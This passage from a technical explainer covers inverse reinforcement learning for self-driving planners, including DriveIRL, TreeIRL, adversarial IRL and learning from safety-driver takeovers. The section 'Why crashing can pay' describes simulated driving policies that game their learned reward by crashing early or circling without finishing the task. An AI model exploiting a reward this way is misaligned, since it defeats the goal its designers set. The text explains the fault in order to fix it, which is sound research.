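Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to predict which streets a driver would take. They recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best other IRL method gave 77.7%, so the improvement over other ways of learning weights was small. The weights were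 easy to interpret, with each additional road segment counting against a route as much as 1.4 extra seconds. Rawat and Rust describe a later route model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, as the largest published use of IRL they know of.

The Pittsburgh network had over 300,000 road segments, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with route length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by working backwards from the destination. At each junction, they sum the exponentiated rewards of all possible routes from there to the destination once, then reuse that total for every route that passes through the junction.

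Movement within a lane has no such finite list, because position, speed and steering can vary by any amount. Z therefore becomes an integral over infinitely many trajectories. Coarse approximations do not help much. A car that could choose among only five actions ten times a second would have 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, possible trajectories over five seconds. Working backwards would instead require a grid of traffic situations. Two position coordinates, speed and heading for the car and three neighbours make 16 variables, and ten values for each give 10¹⁶ situations. Rawat and Rust, following the mathematician Richard Bellman, call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

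Sampling replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number M of candidate trajectories:

Z ≈ exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) + … + exp(R(τ_M))

The candidates' features don't depend on the weights, so a program can compute them once and reuse them in every update. Wu and colleagues needed about a minute to generate candidates for all their training drives and five or six minutes for the whole fit.

They compared this with two other approximations. The first treats the reward as a smooth hill around the human's path, which turns the integral into a formula but requires the human to have driven close to a local optimum. It took 60 to 90 minutes. The second replaces the integral with the single best trajectory and has to search for it again after every update, which took 21 to 30 hours.

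### How well the weights predict driving

Three studies applied sampled maximum-entropy IRL to real driving. Huang and colleagues fitted reward weights to motorway drivers, and Wu and colleagues fitted them to drivers at roundabouts. In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues fitted the weights of a planner that Volkswagen was running in a prototype car.

| Study | Human driving | Learned weights | Candidates | Compared with |
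|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 100 drivers on the US 101 motorway, from NGSIM | 7 for each driver | Up to 33 per scene | One reward for all drivers, driving formulas, constant velocity |
| Wu and colleagues | 113 drives through one roundabout and 233 merges at another | 4, or 6 when merging | Several speed profiles for each collision-free path | Three other IRL methods |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Drives in the prototype without other traffic | 12 | About 4,000 per planning cycle | Random weights and an expert's weights |

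Huang and colleagues fitted all the weights except the one on collisions, which ordinary driving does not determine. To test a reward, they took the three most probable candidate trajectories under it and measured the distance from the closest endpoint to the human's actual position after five seconds. The average error was 2.07 metres for personal rewards and 2.68 metres for a single reward shared by all drivers. A standard pair of formulas for following cars and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave an error of 4.99 metres.

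The size of the learned rewards' lead over the formulas is hard to judge because each formula produced one trajectory, whereas each learned reward was given three attempts. The personal rewards also had an advantage over the shared one, since they were tested on segments that overlapped with the same driver's training segments. The shared reward was learned from only 20 vehicles, so most of the test drivers were not in its training data. Even with the overlap, the personal rewards' error rose by almost a third between training and testing, from 1.57 to 2.07 metres.

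In addition, most of the surrounding vehicles in these tests followed their recorded motion, whereas a car on the road has to predict what other vehicles will do over the next five seconds. When Huang and colleagues used forecasts instead, the error rose to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and 2.72 metres for the shared one, which reduced the benefit of personal weights from 0.61 to 0.41 metres. Choosing the right features mattered at least as much as using personal weights. Removing the feature that measures how much the car makes others brake increased the shared reward's error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres.

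The fitted weights help explain individual decisions. One driver's weights put speed above comfort and penalised slowing other drivers down. Moving left would have slowed the vehicle behind, and staying in lane would have brought the car too close to the one in front. The model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which is what the driver did.

At the roundabouts, Wu and colleagues' predicted trajectories were on average 0.21 metres from the human ones for cars driving freely and 0.066 metres for cars merging in front of or behind another vehicle. The two approximations that sampling replaced had errors of 0.23 and 0.29 metres for free driving and 0.14 metres for merging. These errors are not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' 2 metres, because Wu and colleagues averaged over the whole trajectory and considered only trajectories that shared the human's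 start and goal, so much of each trajectory was known in advance.

When the fitted weights were applied to merging sites with a different road layout, the error for free driving rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres, while the error for merging rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. This supports Russell's argument that a reward carries over to new conditions, at least for the interactive cases, although both sites involved the same basic manoeuvre.

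### Learned weights against an expert's weights

Rosbach and colleagues come closest to comparing a learned reward with a hand-written one. In every planning cycle, their planner generates thousands of candidate trajectories, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, and picks the highest-reward one that meets fixed constraints. An expert had tuned the reward by hand. Its twelve features include jerk, distance to the kerb and lane centre, stopping at zebra crossings, and a penalty for creeping forward when the car should stop completely.

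A human then drove the car with object recognition switched off, because Rosbach and colleagues wanted to tune basic driving style before adding other traffic. The planner can't reproduce a human path exactly, so they used its candidate trajectories closest to the human's path as the demonstrations. They fitted separate weights for straight and curvy roads and measured how far the planner's chosen trajectory was from the human's on a test route.

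| Starting weights | Reduction in distance, straight road | Reduction in distance, curvy road |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 43% |
| Expert-tuned | 22% | 4% |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that learning beat manual tuning. It did on their measure, similarity to a human drive, though only just on curves. But IRL was optimising for that similarity, and the expert who tuned the weights by hand may not have been. The expert had also tuned one set of weights for general driving, whereas each learned set had to suit only one type of road. The safer conclusion is that IRL can take over much of the tedious tuning. They did not test whether passengers preferred the result, or how well the learned weights worked when other road users were present.

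### How the candidates bias the weights

Maximum-entropy IRL assigns a probability to each whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. A model that assigns probability turn by turn gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while theirs gives each route a third. Counting each route separately is sensible when the routes really are different, but it also gives near-identical candidates too much influence.

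Suppose the driver in the worked example took the same path, but the sampler produced eight almost identical braking paths instead of one. With zero weights, the average features of the ten candidates would be (0.42, 0.23), and the gradient would be (0.38, −0.13) instead of (0.1, −0.2). The driver would appear to care mostly about progress, because most of the alternatives to her path were slow. With the same penalty, the weights would settle near (4.9, −4.8) instead of (2.3, −4.2). The weight on harshness would then be about as large in magnitude as the weight on progress, instead of 1.8 times as large.

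Wu and colleagues tested their remedy of spreading the candidates evenly over the range of feature values. For free driving, it reduced the average error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For merging, it made the human trajectories more probable but did not bring the best prediction closer to them (0.072 metres with it, 0.067 without). Even spacing still biases the candidates, because it depends on which features the researchers chose and how they scaled them.

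Simulating how other traffic responds also reduced test error. When Huang and colleagues used pure log replay instead, the personal rewards fitted the training data slightly better (an error of 1.53 metres rather than 1.57) but did worse in testing (2.15 rather than 2.07). The shared reward's test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They think the likely reason is that candidates that crash only because replayed traffic doesn't react almost drop out of the sum, although a human could well have chosen them.

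In Rosbach and colleagues' planner, the candidate trajectories depend on the reward, because the planner keeps their number manageable by discarding those that score poorly under the current weights partway through. Starting from the expert's weights gave demonstrations 7% closer to the human drive than starting from random ones. Rosbach and colleagues suggest regenerating the candidates as the weights improve, which should speed up learning but requires computing the features again each time.

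### When a small linear reward is the right choice

A shortage of data is one good reason to use a linear reward. Wu and colleagues also tested a neural-network reward that learned its own features. With 80 training drives, its average error for free driving was 3.73 metres, rising to 46.7 metres at the unfamiliar site. They suspect that the training set was too small and too noisy for a neural network. The result is therefore weak evidence about neural rewards trained on large driving logs, but it clearly favours a handful of well-chosen features when only a few dozen drives are available.

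Even a reward with few weights needs more than a tiny dataset. An inequality that Abbeel and Ng use gives a rough idea of how much data is enough. About 1,130 independent demonstrations are enough to estimate the averages of 7 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, all to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For 70 features, only about 1,590 are enough. The 35 training segments for one of Huang and colleagues' drivers guarantee the averages only to within 0.28, even if the overlapping segments are treated as independent. This is a worst-case bound, and features that vary little between segments need far less data. Still, it is a reason to trust a shared reward, or one that starts from shared weights, more than a personal reward fitted only to a minute of driving.

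The other good reason is that somebody needs to inspect the reward. Suppose that in the worked example a progress of 1 stands for 150 metres and a harshness of 1 stands for braking and acceleration totalling 30 m/s. Weights of (1, −2) then mean that avoiding 1 m/s of harsh speed changes is worth 10 metres of progress. An engineer can judge whether that trade-off is plausible and correct the weights if it isn't.

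Weights that are easy to read can still be misinterpreted. In Wu and colleagues' results, the weight on jerk, relative to a weight of 1 on forward acceleration, was 0.363 for free driving and 0.007 for merging. This roughly fifty-fold difference may not mean that drivers care less about jerk when they merge, because jerk and acceleration tend to rise together, and the fit included a penalty that favours putting the weight on one of them. The two features for closeness to the other car received weights of only 0.007 and 0.022, but none of the candidates collided, so these low weights do not show that drivers were nearly indifferent to a crash.

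A linear reward also cannot make up for a missing feature, and it applies the same weights in every situation. Rosbach and colleagues fitted separate weights for straight and curvy roads, which works as long as engineers can say in advance which situations need different weights. Huang and colleagues question whether their reward would work in ordinary reinforcement learning at all. They fitted it to rank about 30 smooth candidate trajectories in each scene, and a policy in training will produce many trajectories unlike any of them.

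## Learning neural-network rewards from large driving logs

A weighted sum trades features off at the same rate in every scene, so avoiding harsh braking is worth as many metres of progress behind a wobbling cyclist as on an empty road. An engineer can add a feature for the cyclist case, such as harshness multiplied by closeness to a cyclist, but only if she thinks of it. The twelve features in Rosbach and colleagues' planner already form 66 possible pairs. A neural network can learn such combinations from examples, so the trade-off between smooth braking and progress can change with the scene.

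A single weight per feature also can't express a preference that rises and falls as the feature increases. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2016) kept a linear reward but split the range of each of 13 distance sensors into 16 bins, giving 208 weights. For a sensor pointing sideways, the shortest distance got the highest weight, because the human often drove in the lane beside the motorway wall. The next distances got much lower weights, because they meant straddling two lanes. Distances that never occurred in the simulator kept a weight of 0.

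A network can also replace the hand-chosen features. For *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) recorded 13 people driving a golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes over a year. They divided the ground around the cart into 25-centimetre cells and gave the network each cell's average height, its variation in height, and whether it was visible to the laser scanners. The network turned these into a cost for each cell. As in the maximum-entropy method, they trained it by comparing how often the human and the current model visited each cell, but with the added step of passing the differences back through the network to adjust its parameters.

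They report that the learned costs clearly outperformed a hand-designed cost map and kept working with miscalibrated sensors, when the hand-designed map failed. But their 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres add up to roughly three times the distance driven, so many must overlap. They chose the test trajectories at random, so much of the test ground was probably also in the training data.

Neural-network rewards also have drawbacks. Wu and colleagues' neural reward, trained on 80 drives, did far worse than their linear one. An engineer can't check tens of thousands of parameters the way they can check seven weights. A network also scores every input, however unlike its training data, and that score may be badly wrong, whereas Sharifzadeh and colleagues' unvisited bins stayed at a harmless 0.

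### How DriveIRL chooses a path

DriveIRL limits these risks by using a neural network for only part of the planning. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues built it at Motional, the company behind nuPlan, and described it in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ordinary code generates candidate trajectories and removes the dangerous ones, and the network scores the rest. The car follows the highest-scoring trajectory and then repeats the process.

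The generator makes 50 to 150 candidates per scene. They all follow the planned route and differ mainly in acceleration, which ranges from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s².

The safety filter removes a candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. The gap is calculated as if the car followed the candidate for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s². Suppose the car and its leader both drive at 10 m/s, 25 metres apart. The leader would stop after about 14 metres. If the car held its speed for the first second, it would stop after about 34 metres, including the time its brakes take to build up. It would end some 6 metres behind the leader, so this candidate passes. If the car instead sped up at 1.5 m/s² for the first second, it would need about 48 metres to stop and would hit the leader, so the filter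 removes this candidate.

The scoring network has about 88,700 parameters, but its inputs are still six hand-designed groups of features:

- time to collision
- the car's speed, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead
- maximum jerk
- maximum sideways acceleration
- how smoothly the trajectory continues the last second of driving
- how closely it keeps to the speed limit.

The network gives each group a score y_i between −1 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of the six scores, R(τ) = Σ w_i y_i. An engineer can see which group lowered a trajectory's reward. Finding out why is harder, because each group's score can depend on all the others. The formula also limits how extreme an odd score can be, since no trajectory's reward can exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values.

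### Training the scorer

Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network with maximum-entropy IRL. The training target is the candidate closest to the human's path, after the removal of possibly unsafe ones. If the network gives this target the probability P, the loss for the scene is

−(1 − P)² log P

The factor (1 − P)², known as focal loss, makes training concentrate on scenes where the network's output doesn't match what the human did. The ordinary loss, −log P, is 0.11 for a scene with P = 0.9 and 1.61 for a scene with P = 0.2, about 15 times as much. With the extra factor, the losses are 0.001 and 1.03, a ratio of nearly 1,000. Training on logs needs something like this because most driving is uneventful. In this dataset, the car was driving straight in 90% of scenes and had stopped in 29%.

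The dataset contained 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours, all from Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues used three fifths of it for training. They left out lane changes, so the network learned when to speed up and slow down but not when to overtake.

They also retrained the network with one part changed at a time and tested each version in 1,000 simulated scenes. Using the human's actual path as the target, instead of the candidate nearest to it, cut the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55. The actual path looks different from every generated one, so the network can learn to recognise it without learning what makes driving comfortable. Keeping possibly unsafe candidates as targets raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. Training only on the positions the human reached raised the rate of tailgating from 1.5% to 5.5%. The standard version also trained on starting positions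 shifted at random, typically by 0.8 metres sideways and 1.2 metres along the road, so it learned to recover from small errors.

In one of these tests, the network scored each feature group separately, with no interaction between groups. The collision rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8% and comfort fell from 0.84 to 0.78, which suggests that it helps to score each group in the context of the others, as a weighted sum does not. But feeding all the features into one undivided network did even worse on comfort (0.72) and progress, so flexibility alone wasn't enough. Phan-Minh and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a plain weighted sum of the same features, which would have directly tested neural against linear rewards on a large log.

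### DriveIRL in simulation and on the Las Vegas Strip

On 3,000 held-out scenes, DriveIRL stayed an average of 2.35 metres from the human driver's position, compared with 4.48 metres for the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The collision rates were 0.3% for DriveIRL without its safety filter, 0.1% with the filter, and 0.5% for the formula. If these rates count scenes, they amount to about 9, 3 and 15 collisions, so the difference between DriveIRL without the filter and the formula could easily be chance. The formula scored higher on comfort (0.90 against 0.83), although the simulator exaggerated jerk by moving the car directly from point to point.

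On the Strip, a busy street of hotels and casinos, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of unwanted behaviour. With the filter it drove 6.9 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it, such as in construction zones. This was an early demonstration that a car could follow a learned reward in dense traffic. It gives almost no evidence that the filter helped, because even at the unfiltered rate, a car would have about a one-in-five chance of driving 6.9 miles without a takeover for unwanted behaviour.

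### TreeIRL: search first, then score

DriveIRL's generator offers much the same range of accelerations in every scene, so most of its candidates suit any given scene badly. After the filter removes the dangerous ones, there may be no comfortable option left. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also from Motional, replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go-playing programs.

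The search plans eight seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step it can choose one of five values of jerk between −2 and 2 m/s³, so there are 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. It explores a tiny share of them in 400 rounds. In each round, it follows branches that have had high returns or that it has seldom tried, and adds one new step. It then uses the Intelligent Driver Model to estimate the rest of the drive, and updates the average return of every step along the way. Finally, it completes up to 100 of the most visited branches and passes them to the scorer.

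Tomov and colleagues wrote the search's reward function by hand, with fixed weights for jerk, acceleration, deviation from the speed limit, collisions, clearance and stopping distance. TreeIRL therefore uses a hand-written reward to select candidate paths and a learned reward, trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, to choose among them. Comparing TreeIRL with the search alone shows what the learned reward adds.

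The search takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Versions that used a learned policy throughout took 0.9 seconds, too slow for a car that has to replan ten times a second. Tomov and colleagues kept the search small by letting it control only the car's speed along the centre of the lane.

They compared seven planners in closed loop on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios of 20 seconds, with the other road users replayed from the log.

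| Planner | Method | At-fault collisions per 100 scenarios | Progress relative to the human | Scenarios within comfort limits | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule-based formula | 2 | 90% | 92% | 4.53 m |
| Search alone | Tree search, hand-written reward | 1 | 96% | 98% | 3.82 m |
| PBP | Imitation learning | 5 | 92% | 97% | 3.86 m |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 1 | 89% | 38% | 8.44 m |
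| DriveIRL | Learned scorer | 1 | 90% | 99% | 3.53 m |
| DriveIRL with filter | Filter and learned scorer | 1 | 89% | 93% | 3.56 m |
| TreeIRL | Tree search and learned scorer | 1 | 92% | 98% | 3.75 m |

The imitation planner's collisions and Gigaflow's discomfort stand out. Gigaflow's result is hard to interpret because its code was not available and Motional tested its own reimplementation. That version also left the drivable area in 11 of every 100 scenarios. The search and IRL planners have the same collision rates after rounding, and the 7-centimetre difference between TreeIRL and the search alone means little. On this benchmark, adding the learned scorer to the search brought no clear benefit, and the car made somewhat less progress.

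The planners differed more on a harder set of 134 scenarios in which another vehicle suddenly cut in. The search alone collided in 31% of them and TreeIRL in 19%. DriveIRL collided in 34% without its filter and 16% with it. The filter can only remove candidates, so safer ones must often have been available when the learned scorer ranked a dangerous one highest. Sudden cut-ins are rare in logs of expert driving, so the scorer probably did badly because the conditions were unfamiliar. TreeIRL and filtered DriveIRL differed by only about four collisions, which is too few to rank one above the other.

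Motional's full-stack simulator also models the car's physics and the rest of its software. In 717 difficult scenarios, front-collision rates again differed little, ranging from 3% for TreeIRL and filtered DriveIRL to 5% for unfiltered DriveIRL. TreeIRL braked abruptly 0.22 times per simulation, compared with 0.27 for the search alone and 0.18 for DriveIRL.

### What happened on the road

Tomov and colleagues then drove four of the planners on public roads in Las Vegas. The takeover counts below are calculated from the distances and rates they report.

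| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per uncomfortable event, tagged by the crew | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Miles per harsh braking, detected by software | 8.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Miles per abrupt brake tap, detected by software | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

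TreeIRL drove 2.3 times as far between takeovers as the search alone. With only 15 takeovers per system, the true ratio could be from about 1.1 to 4.7, even if routes and traffic were comparable. The learned scorer probably helped, but these results are too imprecise to show how much. TreeIRL had no takeovers for following another car too closely and the search alone had two, which is too few to compare.

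The advantage over unfiltered DriveIRL is too large to be due to chance. Tomov and colleagues describe it as close to two orders of magnitude, which is true for takeovers caused by following too closely, but the ratio for all safety takeovers is about 12.5. DriveIRL also ran with different software for turning plans into steering and braking, which may explain some of the gap. The filtered version had no safety takeovers in 6.9 miles in 2022 and 13 in 88 miles in this test. The new rate, one every 6.8 miles, is consistent with the earlier result.

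The test crew's comfort ratings differed from the software's measurements. The crew tagged uncomfortable moments much less often with TreeIRL than with the search alone. The software detected almost no difference in harsh braking or brake taps, though it detected mild uncomfortable braking about half as often with TreeIRL. The crew may have noticed something that the software didn't detect. If they knew which planner was driving, that could also have influenced their tags. Takeovers involve judgement too. Tomov and colleagues replayed them in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

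### Ranking paths is an easier job than rewarding a policy

Both systems use the learned reward to rank candidate paths while the car is driving. The network only has to rank a good path first among at most 150 that ordinary code has already vetted, so its scores for paths outside that list don't affect which path the car takes.

Training a policy puts other demands on a reward. Suppose an engineer adds 100 to the reward of every candidate in one scene. Each exponential grows by the same factor, so

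exp(R(τ) + 100) / Σ exp(R(τ′) + 100) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

and every probability stays the same. The loss therefore gives the network no reason to put different scenes on a common scale. For ranking this is harmless. A reinforcement learner, however, adds up rewards over many scenes and chooses which scenes to get into. If the network happened to score everything in a traffic jam 100 points higher than everything on an open road, the learner would seek out traffic jams.

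Tomov and colleagues suggest that a learned reward could replace the hand-written one in TreeIRL's search, or train a policy, but they did not try either. The road tests of DriveIRL and TreeIRL used learned rewards only to rank candidate trajectories.

### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial methods learn a reward and train a policy with it at the same time. A network called the discriminator receives what a driver observed and did at a given moment, and estimates the probability D that the driver was human. The policy drives in simulation and receives a higher reward when D is higher. As the policy improves, the discriminator trains on its latest driving to detect the remaining differences from human driving.

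Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses this contest only to obtain a policy. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, GAIL produced more realistic lane keeping and car following than plain imitation on the NGSIM motorway data, especially over longer drives. The discriminator has no built-in driving knowledge, so *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) adds such knowledge to its reward, which reintroduces some hand-written reward.

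Adversarial IRL aims to recover a reward that engineers can use again. Its reward is the log-odds that a moment is human:

r = log D − log(1 − D)

A moment with D = 0.5 earns 0, one with D = 0.8 earns 1.39, and one with D = 0.2 earns −1.39. If the policy matched human driving perfectly, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere and every reward would be 0. To learn a reward that remains useful after training, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) seeks a "disentangled" reward, one that leads to the same best policy as the true reward even when the physics changes, for instance from a dry road to a wet one. This requires the learned reward to depend only on the current state, not on the action. Many driving applications, including the study below, let the discriminator see the action as well, so the argument that the reward will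 transfer doesn't apply to them.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and practice. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists unstable training and heavy computing demands among the hurdles for IRL in general. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that GAIL could learn simulated robot tasks from as few as 200 recorded steps of expert behaviour, but needed up to 25 million steps of practice.

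### Why crashing can pay

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial IRL to create realistic simulated traffic. One policy controls every vehicle for 10 seconds at five steps per second. If a vehicle collides or leaves the road, its episode ends early and it effectively receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

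A good discriminator classifies most of the policy's driving as artificial, so the average reward is negative. If it gives each step a 0.2 probability of being human, the reward per step is the log-odds of that probability, −1.39. A vehicle that survives all 50 steps then earns about −69, while one that crashes after five steps earns about −7. Because the policy is trained to maximise its return, it learns to crash. A better discriminator strengthens this incentive. At a probability of 0.005, surviving earns about −265 and crashing after five steps earns about −26.

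Kostrikov and colleagues described this problem in 2018. They also showed that a common GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), has the opposite fault. It is always positive, so a policy can gain by circling and never finishing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) concludes that rewards that can be positive or negative avoid both faults. The log-odds reward can be either, yet Konstantinidis and colleagues still had to correct it, which supports Kostrikov and colleagues' view that the average matters too. *DERAIL* (2020) offers a simple check, a three-state task in which every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the second version and badly in the first.

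Adding a constant to every reward makes survival worthwhile again. Konstantinidis and colleagues had added 5 points per step in earlier work, but a fixed bonus stops working once the discriminator becomes good enough. Their new method recalculates the bonus in every round n of training:

c(n) = target reward − average reward in round n

The table applies each option to the two discriminators above, assuming every step receives the average reward. It omits discounting, which would shrink the numbers but not change which choice has the higher return.

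| Bonus per step | D = 0.2, crash after 1 s | D = 0.2, full 10 s | D = 0.005, crash after 1 s | D = 0.005, full 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | −69 | −26 | −265 |
| Fixed at 5 | 18 | 181 | −1.5 | −15 |
| Adaptive, target of 9 | 45 | 450 | 45 | 450 |

Crashing again yields more reward than surviving if the bonus is fixed and the discriminator is strong. The adaptive bonus makes surviving worth ten times as much as crashing early, whether or not the discriminator is strong. Every step within a round gets the same bonus, so actions that look more human still get higher rewards.

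Konstantinidis and colleagues tested the change on an existing model, training it seven times with each kind of bonus. On DeepScenario, a collection of drone recordings, the share of vehicles that collided fell from 1.09% to 0.67%. The average distance from the human's final position went from 7.86 to 7.79 metres, a change too small to interpret. On the public INTERACTION dataset, collisions fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the distance rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres, so the vehicles drove a little less like the people in the recordings. For comparison, when their newest network was trained by plain imitation, about 14% of vehicles collided on each dataset.

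The target reward controls this trade-off. As Konstantinidis and colleagues raised it from 1 to 39, collisions became rarer. Realism improved at first, because vehicles that stay on the road stay closer to the human path, then worsened as survival began to outweigh everything else. They chose 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION. The target reward serves much the same purpose as Huang and colleagues' hand-set collision penalty, and people still have to choose it separately for each dataset.

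## Learning from the moments when a driver takes over

Ordinary driving logs contain few mistakes for a reward function to learn from, and takeovers supply some of the missing examples.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 10 m/s along a street of parked vehicles. A cyclist ahead swings out to pass a van, and the car keeps its speed. Three seconds later the safety driver brakes at 5 m/s² and stops within 10 metres, just short of the cyclist. The driver probably disliked the car's plan before the takeover, and braking was probably better than what the car was about to do. The uneventful minutes beforehand were probably tolerable, since the driver didn't intervene. This last inference is the weakest, because people put up with a lot of clumsy driving before they take over.

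### Distance without a takeover

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) built a reward almost entirely from driver takeovers. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the return was roughly the distance driven without a takeover. The car, a two-seat electric Renault with one camera, was limited to 10 km/h and had to follow the lane on 250 metres of private road.

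When the car drove straight ahead at constant speed, the safety driver had to take over 11 times along the road. The best policy trained on compressed camera images needed no takeovers after 11 practice episodes. Those episodes took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres in total, less than the length of the road. A policy trained on raw images still needed one takeover after 35 episodes.

Even in this simple experiment, the safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the policy, usually because another driver wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues gave the safety driver an "undo" command that deleted the episode and restored the previous policy. They also point out that a car could lengthen its drives by avoiding difficult turns, and that the reward does not depend on where the passenger wants to go.

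The reward also becomes less informative as the car improves. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement for automated vehicles in the United States. A car averaging 30 km/h would have to drive nonstop for 65 days to produce one disengagement, and the learning algorithm would still have to work out which earlier decision caused it. Kendall and colleagues multiplied the weight of rewards by 0.9 for each step into the future, so a reward 30 steps away counted for only 4% of its value. That is probably enough for keeping to a lane at walking or cycling speed, but it would give little weight to a bad decision made several seconds before a takeover.

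### Takeovers as limits on value

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use the undisturbed driving and the correction as well. Their method learns a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return the car can expect if it takes action a in state s. Suppose B is the lowest value that the supervising driver finds good enough. In terms of returns, the log then supplies three kinds of constraint:

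- while the car drives undisturbed, Q(s, a) ≥ B
- just before a takeover, Q(s, a) < B
- during the correction, Q(s, a_human) ≥ Q(s, a′) for any other action a′.

In the cyclist example, holding 10 m/s on the empty part of the street falls under the first constraint, and holding it just before the takeover falls under the second. The third ranks the driver's braking above keeping that speed. After each round of driving, the method adds the new constraints to the old ones and fits Q again. In tests on a real robot car and in simulation, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions using about one minute of human control, or a few hundred samples.

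Spencer and colleagues save a lot of human effort by learning a policy that is only good enough. They argue that learning the best action everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere. But an excellent drive and a barely tolerable one satisfy the same constraint if the driver never takes over, even though the difference between them may be most of what matters for a passenger's comfort.

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how interventions come about, which lets them also learn from the moments when nobody intervenes. They report that a few interventions were enough to train a policy in their robot experiments.

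### Why the evidence is noisy

People differ in how much they tolerate. *RLIF* (2023), a study of robots learning from human interventions, represents this with a threshold δ. The supervisor takes over with probability β when

Q_ref(s, a_expert) − Q_ref(s, a_policy) > δ

where Q_ref is the value function by which the supervisor judges the robot. Suppose that braking for the cyclist is worth 8 points more than driving on. A driver with δ = 5 will probably take over, while one with δ = 10 will wait. If an engineer pools their logs, the same plan counts as unwelcome in one car and tolerable in the other, although both drivers value the two actions identically. *RLIF* sets β at about 0.95, so even a driver with a fixed threshold sometimes misses a moment.

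The formula also separates the supervisor's judgment from their skill at the task. A supervisor may correctly judge that the robot is failing but still perform the task badly, in which case the decision to intervene is better evidence than the correction.

Some takeovers have little to do with the quality of the driving. A driver may want to steer for a while, or may brake because the sensors missed an object on the road. In a large set of Chinese fleet logs described below, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation problems, such as the car failing to follow a right turn. A reward model that treated those as evidence about braking or following distance would learn from irrelevant cases.

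Timing is also a problem. The driver in the example braked three seconds after the cyclist swung out. A policy that imitates the recording learns to keep its speed for three seconds and then brake hard, which is the behaviour that made the takeover necessary.

### Tracing a takeover to its cause

Zhou and colleagues try to find the moment that gave the driver a reason to take over. They define that reason as behaviour by another road user that was rare in the policy's training. A generative network, trained on the policy's past experience, predicts where each nearby road user could be one second later. The method draws 1,000 predictions and fits a probability distribution to them. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar. The method searches the seconds before the takeover for the first unfamiliar moment, and discards the takeover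 as casual if there is none.

In the cyclist example, the search would ideally find the cyclist's swerve, three seconds before the takeover. The policy then practises in a simulation of the scene. In some episodes the cyclist repeats the recorded swerve, and in others a behaviour model controls the cyclist, so that the policy doesn't memorise one sequence of events. The hand-written reward consists of speed, progress and a collision penalty. DRARL therefore uses takeovers to choose what the policy practises, but doesn't use them to learn what drivers value.

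Zhou and colleagues used 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou to reconstruct 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which a vehicle cut in. They trained on about 5% of each type and tested on all of them, including variants in which the other road user turned out to be harmless.

| Training | Crossing cases: collided | Crossing cases: passed | Cut-in cases: collided | Cut-in cases: passed |
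|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the log | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Start of the reason picked at random | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

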